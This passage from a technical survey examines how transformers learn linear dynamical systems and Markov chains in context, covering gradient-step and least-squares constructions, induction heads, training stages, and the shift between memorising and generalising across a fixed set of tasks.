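They also give a necessary and sufficient condition for success in this setting. Multiplying the current state by the prompt's average of $x_ix_i^*$ and by the learned step size must leave it unchanged, for every start and every $W$. In practice, this means all non-zero coordinates of the start must have the same size, which rules out Gaussian and most other common distributions. Their example of a start that works has a single non-zero entry, $c$ or $-c$. This case is easy because only that coordinate of the state is ever non-zero, so only one entry of $W$ matters.

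Sander and colleagues avoided the problem of scale by starting every sequence at the all-ones vector. They proved that one gradient step minimises the population loss if each weight block must remain a multiple of the identity. Their layer sums over the prompt without dividing by its length, so the best step size is about $3/(2T_{\max})$, where $T_{\max}$ is the longest training prompt. The estimate of $W$ therefore grows along the sequence, from about half the true matrix a third of the way through to one and a half times the true matrix at the end. The layer that Zheng and colleagues use divides by the number of terms, so its estimate doesn't grow this way. Zheng and colleagues also showed that if gradient descent can change the off-diagonal weights, training on sequences that start at the all-ones vector no longer leads to a plain gradient step. In simulations it led to dense matrices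 with strong diagonals, something like a preconditioned step.

With only one state per token, a single layer needs a different method. Sander and colleagues found that when the $\lambda_j$ are independent, the layer needs at least $d$ heads (parallel attention operations whose outputs the layer adds) to reach zero loss. Its positional weights must also be zero for every state except the most recent, and the layer finds each $\lambda_j$ by comparing the last two states. For real rotations, half as many heads suffice, because the layer can use the identity $2\cos\theta\,R_\theta-I=R_{2\theta}$, where $R_\theta$ is a rotation by $\theta$, to move two steps ahead from the second-to-last state. Both solutions depend on the absence of noise, since two states determine $\lambda_j$ exactly only when they are noiseless. Two noisy states give a poor estimate, which a longer prompt would not improve.

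The same paper tries to justify linear dynamics as a model of language with a test on *Moby-Dick*. It fits a linear map to each run of five consecutive GPT-2 token vectors and finds four times as many runs without an exact fit in shuffled text as in the original. But five vectors in 1,280 dimensions nearly always allow an exact fit unless a token repeats with a different successor, so the test probably measures little more than repetition.

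### More layers approach least squares

One gradient step fails when the initial state is Gaussian because the layer cannot correct for the size of the states in the current prompt. Least squares makes this correction through the factor $X_T^{-1}$, where $X_T$ is the prompt's average of $x_ix_i^\top$. If $C_T$ is the prompt's average of $x_{i+1}x_i^\top$, the least-squares estimate of $W$ is $C_TX_T^{-1}$, and the predicted next state is $C_TX_T^{-1}x_T$.

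Under the causal mask, stacking one-step layers gives a biased method that von Oswald and colleagues expect to be slower than the same number of true gradient steps. Consistent with this, Sander and colleagues found that, beyond three layers, well-tuned gradient descent outperformed trained linear layers by orders of magnitude. The construction by von Oswald and colleagues instead uses its layers to gradually turn the current state $x_T$ into $X_T^{-1}x_T$, with a small regularising term, then takes a single gradient step.

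Their trained models behave much like this construction. As the prompt grew longer, the errors of a six-layer linear model and a seven-layer softmax transformer with MLP blocks fell almost exactly as the constructed algorithm's did. This agreement is more convincing because they had tuned the algorithm for its best performance, not to imitate the transformer. Linear readouts also recovered $X_T^{-1}x_T$ more accurately from later layers than from earlier ones. This doesn't prove that the trained models take the same steps as the algorithm, since different algorithms can produce similar error curves and readout results.

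A competing explanation is that the model finds past states similar to the current one and averages what followed them, as an induction head does. von Oswald and colleagues compared this method with least squares while raising the dimension and the prompt length together. The similarity-based method's error per dimension grew, while that of least squares hardly changed. In high dimensions, they could also replace any softmax layer after the first with a linear one with little effect on performance. For systems whose state is only partly visible, which engineers would handle with Kalman filtering if they knew the system, the first layer learned to collect several past observations instead of one.

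The transformers trained on trajectories could also do ordinary in-context regression, with inputs and labels in alternating tokens, but the copying step kept them from doing it optimally. The first layer pairs every token with its predecessor, so it correctly pairs each $x_i$ with its label $y_i$, but it also pairs $y_i$ with the unrelated input $x_{i+1}$, as if $x_{i+1}$ were the label of $y_i$. With $n$ examples, this adds $n-1$ false pairs. The loss rose briefly before falling, a pattern that other researchers have seen in language models.

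### Logarithmic depth is enough for noisy systems

Cole and colleagues give an upper bound on the number of layers needed for a given accuracy. Their systems start at zero and have Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$. $W$ is symmetric, with all eigenvalues between $w_{\min}$ and $w_{\max}$, two fixed numbers strictly between 0 and 1. The matrices of different systems need not share eigenvectors. Multiplying by $W$ shrinks the state at every step, but the noise keeps the sequence from decaying to zero. They measure error as the expected squared distance between the prediction and $Wx_T$ for the worst $W$ in the range, so the unpredictable noise in the next state doesn't count.

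They proved that some linear transformer of depth $O(\log T)$ has error $O(\log T/T)$ on prompts of length $T$, comparable to least squares itself. The difficult part of least squares is the inverse. But the prediction needs only the vector $z=X_T^{-1}x_T$, which solves $X_Tz=x_T$, and a classical method called Richardson iteration finds it without inverting anything:

$$z_0=0,\qquad z_\ell=z_{\ell-1}+\alpha\,(x_T-X_Tz_{\ell-1}).$$

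The bracketed term measures how far the current guess is from satisfying the equation, and $\alpha$ is a step size. If $z$ is the true solution, the error is $z-z_\ell=(I-\alpha X_T)^\ell z$, so with a suitable $\alpha$ it shrinks by a constant factor at every step.

For example, let $X_T$ be diagonal with entries 4 and 1, and let $x_T=(4,1)$, so that the solution is (1, 1). With $\alpha=0.4$, the first three guesses are (1.6, 0.4), (0.64, 0.64) and (1.22, 0.78). Each step reduces the distance to the solution by 40%, so about 0.6% of the initial distance remains after ten steps.

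One step takes one layer. Each token holds two copies of the current guess alongside $x_t$ and $x_{t-1}$. Attention uses the guess as the query and the states as both keys and values to compute $X_tz_{\ell-1}$, and a linear map then adds $\alpha x_t$. A final layer uses older states as keys and newer ones as values to multiply the last guess by $C_t$. Its residual connection also adds an unwanted copy of the guess, which the linear map subtracts using the second copy stored in each token. All positions run this procedure in parallel, each on its own history.

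The depth follows from balancing two errors. Stopping after $L$ steps leaves a squared error of order $c^{2L}$, where each step shrinks the error by a factor $c$. Least squares itself has an error of order $\log T/T$ because the prompt has only $T$ states. Choosing $L=\log T/(2\log(1/c))$ reduces the stopping error to order $1/T$. With $c=0.6$, that takes 7 steps for a prompt of 1,000 states and 14 for a million.

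The constants in the general proof are far worse, because it uses very cautious bounds on the eigenvalues of $X_T$. With ten dimensions and $w_{\max}=0.9$, those bounds would require well over a thousand layers at $T=1{,}000$, whereas the long-run covariance of such a system suggests that about nine would be enough. The theorem also shows only that suitable weights exist. Cole and colleagues leave open whether training produces them, and bounds on the effect of finite pretraining data are a separate line of work.

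### One layer is not enough

The lasting error that Cole and colleagues proved for a single layer follows from a limiting calculation. Take a one-dimensional system $x_t=wx_{t-1}+\xi_t$. A linear attention layer predicts the next value as $x_T$ times an estimate of $w$, which it builds from the prompt's averages of $x_i^2$ and $x_ix_{i-1}$. As the prompt grows, these averages settle at $V=\sigma^2/(1-w^2)$ and $wV$. The estimate of $w$ therefore tends to $V(\alpha_1w+\alpha_2)$, where $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ depend only on the layer's weights, and the error tends to

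$$V\,\big(V(\alpha_1w+\alpha_2)-w\big)^2.$$

The paper prints a plus sign before the last $w$, a slip that doesn't affect the conclusion. With noise of variance one, $V=1/(1-w^2)$, and the error is zero only if

$$w^3+(\alpha_1-1)\,w+\alpha_2=0.$$

This cubic has no $w^2$ term, so its three roots sum to zero and cannot all be positive. The layer can therefore be exactly right for at most two positive values of $w$, but the tasks cover a whole interval of values.

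To make the layer exact at 0.3 and 0.7, for instance, the third root has to be −1, which gives $\alpha_1=\alpha_2=0.21$. The estimate then simplifies to $0.21/(1-w)$:

| True $w$ | Estimate from an infinitely long prompt |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.23 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.42 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | 2.10 |

At $w=0.9$ the layer does worse than one that always predicts zero.

The theorem shows that some error remains, but that error can be small. With the best choice of $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$, the worst-case limiting error is about 0.10 if $w$ ranges from 0.1 to 0.9, and only about 0.003 if it ranges from 0.3 to 0.7. For comparison, the noise that no predictor can avoid has variance 1. Whether the limitation matters in practice therefore depends on how much the tasks differ.

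$V$ depends on the task, unlike the covariance of i.i.d. inputs, so pretraining cannot store $V^{-1}$ in the weights. In the noiseless systems, the scale varied with the starting state instead. In both cases, the layer would have to divide by a quantity available only from the prompt.

The proof covers one-dimensional systems and linear attention, with no linear map after the attention and no use of $x_{T-1}$ in the query. It also requires bounded weights, though the bound can be arbitrarily large. Cole and colleagues expect the result to hold for general single layers and for higher dimensions. The limiting calculation supports the claim about general layers. Using $x_{T-1}$ doesn't help, because only the coefficient of $x_T$ multiplies the latest noise, and that coefficient still has to equal $w$. A linear map that adds a multiple of $x_T$ adds a $w^2$ term to the cubic, so the layer can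 be exact at three positive values of $w$ instead of two, but still not on an interval.

They left open whether some fixed number of layers is enough for all prompt lengths. The one-dimensional limit suggests that no fixed number is enough for linear attention whose weights do not change with $T$. A fixed number of layers can only produce polynomials of bounded degree in $V$ and $wV$, and recovering $w$ from $wV$ requires dividing by $V$, which no such polynomial can do. Von Oswald and colleagues designed a different kind of layer, the mesa-layer, that solves regularised least squares exactly in a single step. A copying layer followed by a mesa-layer is therefore enough at any prompt length, and this two-layer hybrid was the most accurate model in their experiments.

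### Forecasting one fixed process

*Why Do Transformers Fail to Forecast Time Series In-Context?* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies autoregressive processes of order $p$, where each value is a weighted sum of the previous $p$ values plus noise. Each token holds a window of $p+1$ consecutive values, and the last window has a zero in place of the value to forecast. The paper proves that, for any finite series, one layer of linear attention has a larger expected error than the best linear predictor. For Gaussian processes, the gap shrinks like $1/n$, where $n$ is the length of the series. This seems at first to contradict the lower bound from Cole and colleagues, in whose systems the error never vanishes.

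The two results are consistent because Zhou and colleagues choose the best attention weights for one fixed process, whereas the lower bound requires the same weights to work for every $w$. With the process fixed, their layer has no hidden task to infer. The linear predictor it is compared with also uses the true coefficients, so it is Bayes-optimal and no model could beat it. The theorem adds that one attention layer does strictly worse.

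The gap arises because the slot for the forecast starts at zero and only attention can write to it. What attention writes is a recent value multiplied by averages over the series. Even when the right coefficient is a known constant, the layer has to build it from averages that fluctuate by about $1/\sqrt n$, which adds about $1/n$ to the squared error. A linear map from the last window to the forecast, which the transformer blocks of Cole and colleagues include, would close the gap. Because the theorem is about a stripped-down layer, it does little to explain why full transformers often forecast less accurately than linear models on real benchmarks.

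Zhou and colleagues also show that forecasts collapse exponentially towards the mean when the layer feeds its own predictions back in to look further ahead. The best possible forecasts of a stable process do the same, so the collapse alone is not a defect. For example, if each value is 0.9 times the last plus noise, the best forecast ten steps ahead is about 0.35 times the current value. The evidence against attention is that linear regression does better at every horizon, which they also show. The lower bound of Cole and colleagues measures the distance to $Wx_T$, which excludes the noise, so Zhou and colleagues misread the bound when they dismiss it as largely a reflection of intrinsic noise.

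### Prompts made of several Markov sequences

A prompt can also contain many short trajectories of one system instead of a single long one. *Optimality and NP-Hardness of Transformers in Learning Markovian Dynamical Functions* (Ding, Lu et al., 2025) studies prompts of $n$ complete sequences and one whose last state is missing. All sequences within a prompt come from the same two-state Markov chain, and each prompt has new transition probabilities. Each token holds a whole sequence of $d+1$ states, so attention compares sequences with each other.

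The prediction of a single linear layer depends only on products of an entry of a vector $b$ with an entry of a matrix $A$. Ding and colleagues treat each distinct sum of such products as a free variable and collect these variables in a list $X$. The loss is strictly convex in $X$, so it has a unique minimiser $X^*$, for which they give a formula. For sequences of two states, they also convert $X^*$ back into weights. Many of these weights are zero in regression with zero-mean Gaussian inputs, but they generally are not here, because the states take the values 0 and 1, have a non-zero mean and depend on each other.

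Longer sequences limit what a layer can produce. For sequences of six states, $X$ has 105 entries, but $b$ and $A$ together have only 36, so most of the possible lists cannot be produced by any layer. Ding and colleagues give an example in which no layer can produce $X^*$ itself.

Their main theorem is that recovering $b$ and $A$ from $X^*$ is NP-hard as $d$ grows, which would mean no efficient algorithm exists unless P = NP. Even if the theorem is true, it would not make training or prediction hard. Gradient descent adjusts the weights directly and never uses $X^*$, and a prediction requires only one forward pass, which takes little compute.

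The theorem also appears to be wrong as stated. For each column $a_j$ of $A$, the entries of $X$ are the coefficients of the product $(b\cdot z)(a_j\cdot z)$, where $z$ is a vector of variables. If $b=(1,2)$ and $a_j=(3,-1)$, the product is $3z_1^2+5z_1z_2-2z_2^2$, and factoring it recovers $b$ and $a_j$ up to scale and order. With more variables, an eigendecomposition of the coefficients leaves at most two candidate directions for $b$. Once $b$ is fixed, the equations for $A$ are linear. This procedure takes polynomial time and also detects when no solution exists. The proof sketch relies on the hardness of a general class of problems whose coefficients can be chosen freely, but here the coefficients are fixed. Finding the best weights when none produce $X^*$ exactly may well be hard, but the theorem doesn't address that problem.

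Depth also helped in their experiments. On three-state chains, with ten complete sequences per prompt, accuracy rose from 0.55 with one linear layer to 0.98 with three. The 0.98 accuracy is puzzling because, if the transition probabilities were uniformly random, even a predictor that knew them would guess the next state correctly only about 60% of the time. The chains must have been much more predictable, or the accuracy must measure something other than correct guesses of a random next state.

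## First-order Markov chains

In the Markov prompts of Ding and colleagues, each token held a whole sequence, so the layer did not have to learn to pair each state with the one before it. In the more common version, each token is one state of a single sequence, and the model has to find these pairs itself. The sequence is a first-order Markov chain, so each state depends only on the one before it. The task is the transition matrix, whose row $i$ gives the probability of each next state after state $i$.

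*The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman et al., 2024) introduced the set-up that many later papers use. Each prompt is a sequence from a Markov chain with a new transition matrix. The rows of the matrix are independent, uniform draws from all possible probability distributions over the states, which means that each row follows a Dirichlet distribution with all parameters equal to one. The model outputs a probability for each possible next state. Pretraining minimises the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next state.

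### Counting plus one

The Bayes-optimal predictor for this task is short enough to derive in full. Take two states, A and B, and suppose the prompt ends in A. Let $\theta$ be the unknown probability that B follows A. If the prompt contains $n$ transitions out of A, of which $c$ lead to B, their likelihood is $\theta^c(1-\theta)^{n-c}$. Transitions out of B depend on the other row, which is independent, so they cancel. The log loss is lowest when the predictor outputs the posterior mean of $\theta$, which under a uniform prior is

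$$\frac{\int_0^1\theta^{c+1}(1-\theta)^{n-c}\,d\theta}{\int_0^1\theta^{c}(1-\theta)^{n-c}\,d\theta}=\frac{c+1}{n+2}.$$

With $K$ states, the same calculation gives $(c+1)/(n+K)$. The predictor counts how often each state has followed the current one and adds one to every count. Bondaschi, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025) call this Laplacian smoothing in *From Markov to Laplace*. If the Dirichlet parameters all equal $\beta$ instead of one, the predictor adds $\beta$ to each count.

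In the prompt A B A A B A, B followed A twice and A followed A once. Raw counting gives B a probability of 2/3 of coming next, and the optimal predictor gives it 3/5. The difference matters most early in a prompt. If A has appeared once and was followed by B, raw counting gives B a probability of 1 the next time A appears, and the log loss is infinite if another A follows instead.

Edelman and colleagues draw the first token from the chain's stationary distribution, the long-run frequencies of its states, so the first token is also evidence about the transition matrix. A prompt that starts with A probably comes from a chain that spends much of its time in A. Including this evidence lowers the probability of B in the example from 0.60 to about 0.57. The effect becomes negligible in long prompts.

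### The induction head

A two-layer attention circuit called an induction head can do the counting. In the first layer, the attention scores depend only on distance, and a large score at distance one makes each position copy the previous token and store it alongside its own. In the second layer, the query is the last position's own token, the keys are the copied tokens at the other positions, and the values are those positions' own tokens. The query therefore matches every position right after an earlier occurrence of the current token.

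| Position | Token (value) | Copied previous token (key) | Second-layer weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | 0 |
| 2 | B | A | 1/3 |
| 3 | A | B | 0 |
| 4 | A | A | 1/3 |
| 5 | B | A | 1/3 |
| 6 (query A) | A | B | 0 |

The output is the average of the values at positions 2, 4 and 5, which is 2/3 B and 1/3 A. The weights in the table assume that matches have very large scores and that the second layer ignores position 1. That position has no predecessor, and softmax weights must sum to one, so the first layer copies the position's own token instead. If the second layer included position 1, the circuit would count an extra transition from A to A and give B a probability of 1/2.

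This circuit uses raw counts. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, show how attention can supply the "plus one". They put a special beginning-of-sequence token before the prompt, with a value vector split equally between all states. If this token's attention score exceeds that of a match by $\ln 2$, the token gets the weight of two matches and adds one count each to A and B. The counts are then 3 for B and 2 for A, so the estimated probability of B is 3/5.

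Softer attention has a similar effect without the special token. If a match gets only six times the weight of a non-match, positions 3 and 6 add a little weight to A, and the estimate for B is again 3/5. The two methods agree on this prompt by coincidence, because softer attention blends the pair counts with the prompt's overall token frequencies instead of adding a constant.

One softmax attention layer acting directly on the tokens cannot do this matching, because the score between positions 6 and 5 can depend on the tokens at those two positions but not on the token at position 4. In the experiments of Bondaschi and colleagues, one-layer transformers failed on this task, two-layer transformers came close to the optimal predictor, and a single layer of the recurrent architecture Mamba came even closer. Mamba mixes neighbouring tokens in a short convolution before its recurrence. This convolution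 serves the same function as the first attention layer in a two-layer transformer, and Mamba failed without it.

Olsson and colleagues argued in 2022 that induction heads account for much of in-context learning in language models, and that they form during a sudden drop in the training loss. Their evidence was causal for small attention-only models and mostly correlational for larger ones. In 2023, Bietti and colleagues studied how induction heads form in models trained on synthetic data. All their sequences came from one fixed Markov chain, except that the token following each "trigger" token was chosen at random for each sequence and stayed the same within it. The model had to store the chain in its weights and copy from the prompt the tokens that followed the triggers. The task of Edelman and colleagues has no fixed chain to store, and the head has to estimate probabilities instead of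 copying one certain answer.

### Three stages of training

Edelman and colleagues trained two-layer attention-only transformers on sequences of 100 tokens, mainly from chains with two or three states. The models were tiny, with one attention head per layer and 16 numbers representing each token. They repeatedly compared the models' predictions during training with those of three simple strategies.

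At first, the predictions were close to uniform. The loss then dropped quickly, and the predictions matched the unigram strategy, which uses how often each state has occurred in the prompt and ignores order. After a long plateau, the loss dropped sharply again, and the predictions matched the bigram strategy, which uses counts of consecutive pairs. The loss ended near the Bayes optimum. The stages occurred in the same order in ten runs with different random seeds, but their timing varied. By the end, the first layer attended to the previous token and the second to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current one, as in the construction. A one-layer model never learned to use more than single-token frequencies, even with eight times as much training.

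Training can easily stall at the unigram strategy because that strategy achieves most of the possible reduction in loss. For two-state chains and long prompts, the average loss is 1 bit per token for uniform guessing, 0.81 bits for a predictor that uses the true single-token frequencies, and 0.69 bits for one that uses the true transition matrix. The first drop in the loss, from uniform guessing to the unigram strategy, is therefore about 60% of the possible improvement.

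Edelman and colleagues suspected that the unigram solution also delays learning of the bigram solution. They trained models on chains that spend half their time in each state, so that single-token frequencies carry no information. These models learned the bigram solution much sooner and without a long plateau, even when tested on the original mix of chains. This result fits their explanation, but neighbouring tokens are also more strongly correlated on average in the balanced chains, which could have sped up learning by itself. If $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities of leaving the two states, this correlation is $1-p-q$. Its square averages 1/6 over the original chains and about 1/3 over the balanced ones.

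### Two gradient steps on a two-state model

To explain the stages, Edelman and colleagues analysed a simplified model with no softmax. At position $t$, its score for state $i$ is

$$\sum_{r\le t}\mathbb 1[x_r=i]\sum_{\ell\ge0}v_\ell\,W_{x_t,\,x_{r-\ell}},$$

where the inner sum stops at the start of the prompt. The number $v_\ell$ is the weight on looking back $\ell$ places and stands in for the first layer. The matrix $W$ compares the current token with the token found there and stands in for the second. If $v_1=1$, the other $v_\ell$ are zero and $W$ is the identity, the score is exactly the pair count. If only $v_0$ is non-zero and all entries of $W$ are equal, the model counts single tokens.

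They started with all the $v_\ell$ equal and all the entries of $W$ equal, and calculated gradient steps on the population loss for two-state chains. The first step increases the diagonal entries of $W$ about four times as much as the others, so the second layer starts to match equal tokens. This step doesn't help the first layer, because it increases $v_0$ most and the other $v_\ell$ by less the greater the distance, which pushes the model towards counting single tokens. $v_1$ becomes the largest weight only in the second step, when $W$ already gives matching tokens more weight.

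The calculation also predicts that, on the way to the solution, the first layer will favour looking back any odd number of places, even though only a distance of one is useful in the end. The correlation between tokens $\ell$ places apart is $(1-p-q)^\ell$. At odd distances this is positive for chains that tend to repeat a state and negative for chains that tend to alternate, so it helps to distinguish them. At even distances it is positive for both kinds. Edelman and colleagues found the same pattern in their trained transformers shortly before the second drop in the loss.

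These results explain why the second layer learns first, but they don't prove that ordinary training reaches the bigram solution. The theorem showing that training can reach it changes the training data between the two gradient steps. The second step uses only chains in which both states have the same probability of repeating, close to one half. It also applies weight decay strong enough to erase the old second-layer weights, so the first step affects the result only through the second gradient. The theorem uses a margin loss with a margin wide enough to make the loss linear in the model's outputs, and it holds in the limit of long prompts.

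The proof uses a larger learning rate for the second step than for the first, by a factor of about the prompt length. The paper's main text mistakenly gives the first step the larger rate. At a constant learning rate, the second stage would therefore be slower, which is consistent with the plateau. The theorem on causal trees by Nichani and colleagues includes a full convergence proof for a softmax model as a special case, though the layers are trained in separate stages.

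### Three numbers that grow into an induction head

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) keeps the softmax and trains all layers together, but simplifies the task. Each prompt contains $N$ item-label pairs followed by one of the items again, and the model has to output that item's label. The items and labels are random vectors, and random position vectors link each label to its item. The model can copy the answer from one place in the prompt, so it doesn't need to estimate transition probabilities.

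The model is a two-layer disentangled transformer, meaning that each layer appends its output to its input instead of adding the two. It has no MLP blocks or value matrices, and a single matrix replaces the separate query and key weights. With vectors of $D$ numbers, it has $28D^2$ weights, or 28,672 for $D=32$. Muşat and colleagues proved that gradient descent on the population loss, starting from zero, keeps these weights in a 19-dimensional subspace for any $D$ and $N$.

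The proof uses symmetry. Rotating all the items and labels together doesn't change the distribution of the data, so it cannot change the average gradient. Only multiples of the identity matrix stay the same under every rotation and reflection, so each block of weights that compares items or labels has a single free number. A similar argument leaves two free numbers for each block that compares positions. The other blocks stay at zero.

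In experiments, only three of the 19 numbers became large, and these correspond to the parts of an induction head. One makes each label attend to its item in the first layer, another matches the query with the copied items in the second layer, and the last passes the retrieved label to the output. When Muşat and colleagues trained only these three, the loss fell in nearly the same way, but slightly faster. The limit of 19 is proved, but only experiments show that three are enough.

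They then proved how long the three numbers take to grow, defining emergence as the first time a number reaches 1/2. The output weight emerges first, after a time proportional to $N$. Untrained attention returns the average of everything in the prompt, and the correct label makes up about $1/(2N)$ of that average, so the gradient is of order $1/N$. This early solution resembles the unigram stage in Markov chains because it also averages the prompt, ignoring order.

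The model learns the matching weight next, in a time of order $N^2$. The gradient for this weight is smaller by another factor of $N$, because the untrained first layer puts only a small trace of each item into its label. The model learns the copying weight last, also within a time of order $N^2$. Doubling the number of pairs in a long prompt therefore roughly quadruples the training time. As in the two-step calculation of Edelman and colleagues, the second layer learns before the first.

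The timing theorem needs much stronger assumptions than the 19-dimensional result. It assumes that only the three numbers can change, that all the input vectors are perpendicular, and that the query always repeats the last item. The last assumption makes the problem easier, because the correct label is then the only token between the queried item and the query. If the item came earlier, every later token would contain a trace of it and compete for attention. The experiments that confirmed the quadratic growth made the same assumptions, so they don't test the case where the item comes earlier.

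### A chain stored in the weights

Makkuva, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024), in *Attention with Markov*, also study transformers on Markov data, but they draw all training sequences from the same two-state chain. The model can therefore store the transition probabilities in its weights instead of estimating them from the prompt. One layer is enough because the prediction depends only on the current token. The layer can make this prediction without its attention output, using the copy of the token that bypasses attention.

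They proved that weights giving the exact transition probabilities always exist and minimise the population loss. Whether training finds them depends on the chain. Let $p$ be the probability of moving from state 0 to state 1, and $q$ the probability of moving back. If $p+q>1$ and the model uses the same vector to represent the input token and to read out the prediction (weight tying), the loss also has a bad local minimum where the model predicts the stationary distribution whatever the prompt.

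A rough explanation is that near this point, the current token's effect on the prediction is the dot product of the shared vector with itself, which cannot be negative. A small vector can therefore only make state 1 more likely after a 1 than after a 0. When $p+q>1$, the opposite holds in the true chain, so small changes to the vector increase the loss.

With $p=0.5$ and $q=0.8$, the correct probability of a 1 is 0.5 after a 0 and 0.2 after a 1, but the trained one-layer model predicted about 0.38 in both cases. Without weight tying, the bad minimum becomes a saddle point, where the loss decreases in some directions, and training reached the correct solution. Models with two or more layers also reached it, after their loss plateaued at the level given by predicting the stationary distribution.

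This plateau looks like the one in the experiments of Edelman and colleagues, but one-layer models fail for different reasons in the two settings. When all prompts come from one fixed chain, a one-layer model can solve the task perfectly, but training does not always find that solution. Better training does not help when each prompt comes from a new chain, because one layer of attention cannot match tokens by their predecessors.

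### When counting plus one is not optimal

Counting plus one is the best predictor only if the rows of the transition matrix are independent. In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) tested whether transformers learn to do better when the rows are related. In one test, each of 16 symbols stands for a hidden pair of coordinates, one with two states and one with eight, and each coordinate follows its own Markov chain. The assignment of symbols to pairs changes from prompt to prompt. An unrestricted 16-state matrix has 240 free parameters, but the two smaller matrices have only 58 in total, so a model that infers the assignment can learn the chain from far fewer tokens.

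They measured the extra loss compared with a predictor that is given the true chain. After 1,024 tokens, counting plus one had an extra loss of 0.124 bits per token. The Bayes-optimal predictor, which is given the process that generates prompts but not the code or the matrices, had 0.038. Two-layer transformers had 0.143 and 0.134 in two runs, slightly worse than counting plus one. Eight-layer models, trained on four times as many sequences, reached 0.040 in both runs. The larger models must be combining evidence across rows, since the best predictor that counts each row separately has three times as much extra loss.

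Transformers also resembled the Bayesian predictor on data that violated the training assumptions. Feder and Urbanke tested transformers trained on chains with a known code, replacing the transition matrices after 256 tokens without signalling the change. The Bayesian predictor assumes a constant chain, so it keeps counting the outdated transitions. They predicted from its behaviour that replacing both matrices would add 0.345 bits to the loss at token 1,024, twice the increase from replacing one. The measured increase for the transformer was 0.350 bits.

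## Training on a limited number of tasks: memorising or generalising

Edelman and colleagues drew a new transition matrix for every training sequence, and Makkuva and colleagues used one matrix for all of them. An intermediate setup uses a fixed list of $K$ chains and draws each sequence afresh from a randomly chosen chain on the list. A model can lower its loss on such data by storing the $K$ matrices in its weights and using the prompt only to identify the current chain, or by estimating the transition probabilities from the prompt, as an induction head does. Both methods work on the training chains, but only estimation works on new ones.

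Memorising helps because identifying a memorised chain takes less evidence than estimating its transition probabilities. A ten-state transition matrix has 90 free probabilities, and estimating them adds about $45/n$ nats to the loss per token after $n$ tokens (a nat is 1.44 bits). That is 0.045 nats after 1,000 tokens. Picking one chain out of 128 takes only seven bits. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, calculated that with 128 chains, an ideal memorising predictor comes close to its lowest loss after about 100 tokens. The estimating predictor needs about 10,000 tokens to perform comparably.

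### Four predictors

Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, described trained models with four predictors. A predictor uses either unigram or bigram statistics, and it either memorises or generalises. The memorising predictors compute

$$\hat p(j)=\sum_{k=1}^K\alpha_k\,T^{(k)}_{ij},$$

where $i$ is the current state, $T^{(k)}$ is the matrix of chain $k$, and $\alpha_k$ is the probability of that chain given the prompt. The bigram version calculates $\alpha_k$ from the transitions in the prompt, and the unigram version from the state frequencies alone. The generalising predictors use only counts from the prompt.

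Suppose the training list has two chains. Chain X moves from A to B with probability 0.8 and from B to A with probability 0.8, so it spends half its time in A. Chain Y has probabilities 0.2 and 0.6 and spends three quarters of its time in A. For the prompt A B A A B A, the predictors give:

| Predictor | Evidence from the prompt | Probability of B next |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram, memorising | State frequencies give chain X a probability of 0.44 | 0.46 |
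| Bigram, memorising | Transitions give chain X a probability of 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Unigram, generalising | Two of six tokens are B | 0.38 |
| Bigram, generalising | Two of three transitions from A lead to B | 0.60 |

The last two rows add one to every count.

Park and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on 512-token sequences drawn from sets of between 4 and 2,048 ten-state chains. They shuffled prompts to test whether a model used the order of the tokens. To detect memorising, they gave the model a sequence from a new chain and checked whether its predictions were closer to the transition matrices of the training chains than to an equally large set of random matrices. Models trained on few chains memorised, while those trained on more than about 64 generalised. In some runs with an intermediate number of chains, generalisation appeared and then faded with further training, as Singh and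 colleagues had reported in 2023 for a different task.

A weighted average of the four predictors reproduced the models' outputs almost perfectly. Park and colleagues fitted the weights on training chains only, but they also predicted how the error on new chains rose and fell during training. Generalisation therefore fades because weight gradually shifts from the bigram generalising predictor to the bigram memorising predictor, which has the lower training loss.

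Making the model four times wider raised the number of chains needed for bigram generalising sixteenfold, to 1,024, presumably because a larger model memorises faster. With only two states, bigram generalising almost never appeared, even with 2,048 chains. This second result is hard to interpret because memorising and generalising give nearly the same predictions with that many two-state chains. A two-state chain has two free probabilities, so 2,048 random chains cover the possibilities with gaps of about 0.02, while a 512-token prompt typically determines each probability only to within about 0.03.

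### A circuit for each predictor

Showing that a model's outputs match a predictor's doesn't show how the model computes them. Gibson and colleagues looked for the circuits in a two-layer transformer with an MLP block after each attention layer, trained on ten-state chains with a context of 256 tokens. They replaced the vector passing along one internal connection at a time with its average over many sequences, measured how much the predictions changed, and kept the connections that mattered.

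| Predictor | First attention layer | First MLP block | Second attention layer | Second MLP block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram, generalising | Averages the prompt | Turns frequencies into a prediction | Not needed | Not needed |
| Unigram, memorising | Averages the prompt | Combines the average with the current state | Minor role | Helps look up the next-state probabilities |
| Bigram, generalising | Copies the previous state | Encodes the pair of states | Finds what followed the current state earlier | Turns the result into a prediction |
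| Bigram, memorising | Copies the previous state | Encodes the pair of states | Averages the encoded pairs | Looks up the next-state probabilities |

Bigram generalising uses an induction head. Bigram memorising uses the same first attention layer, but its second layer spreads attention over the whole prompt instead of focusing it on matches. The resulting average is a task vector that represents which chain produced the prompt. When Gibson and colleagues inserted the task vector from a chain B sequence while the model processed a chain A sequence, the model predicted with chain B's transition matrix. Linear readouts also indicated that the vector encodes the probable identity of the chain rather than the transition counts.

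They traced the memorising circuits in a model trained on 32 chains. With 64 or 128 chains, the circuit needed many more connections to reproduce the model's performance, although swapping task vectors still worked. The table is therefore a simplification for those models.

Bigram memorising needs the first MLP block to encode pairs of states nonlinearly, because averaging would otherwise lose the information about which states occur together. In the repeating sequences ABAB… and AABB…, half of the current states are A and half of the previous states are A. An encoding that adds a vector for the current state to a vector for the previous state therefore has the same average in both sequences. A feature that is 1 when A immediately follows B and 0 otherwise averages 1/2 in the first sequence and 1/4 in the second, but computing it requires combining the two states nonlinearly. The second MLP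 block then has to store the transition matrices and use the task vector and the current state to retrieve the right row.

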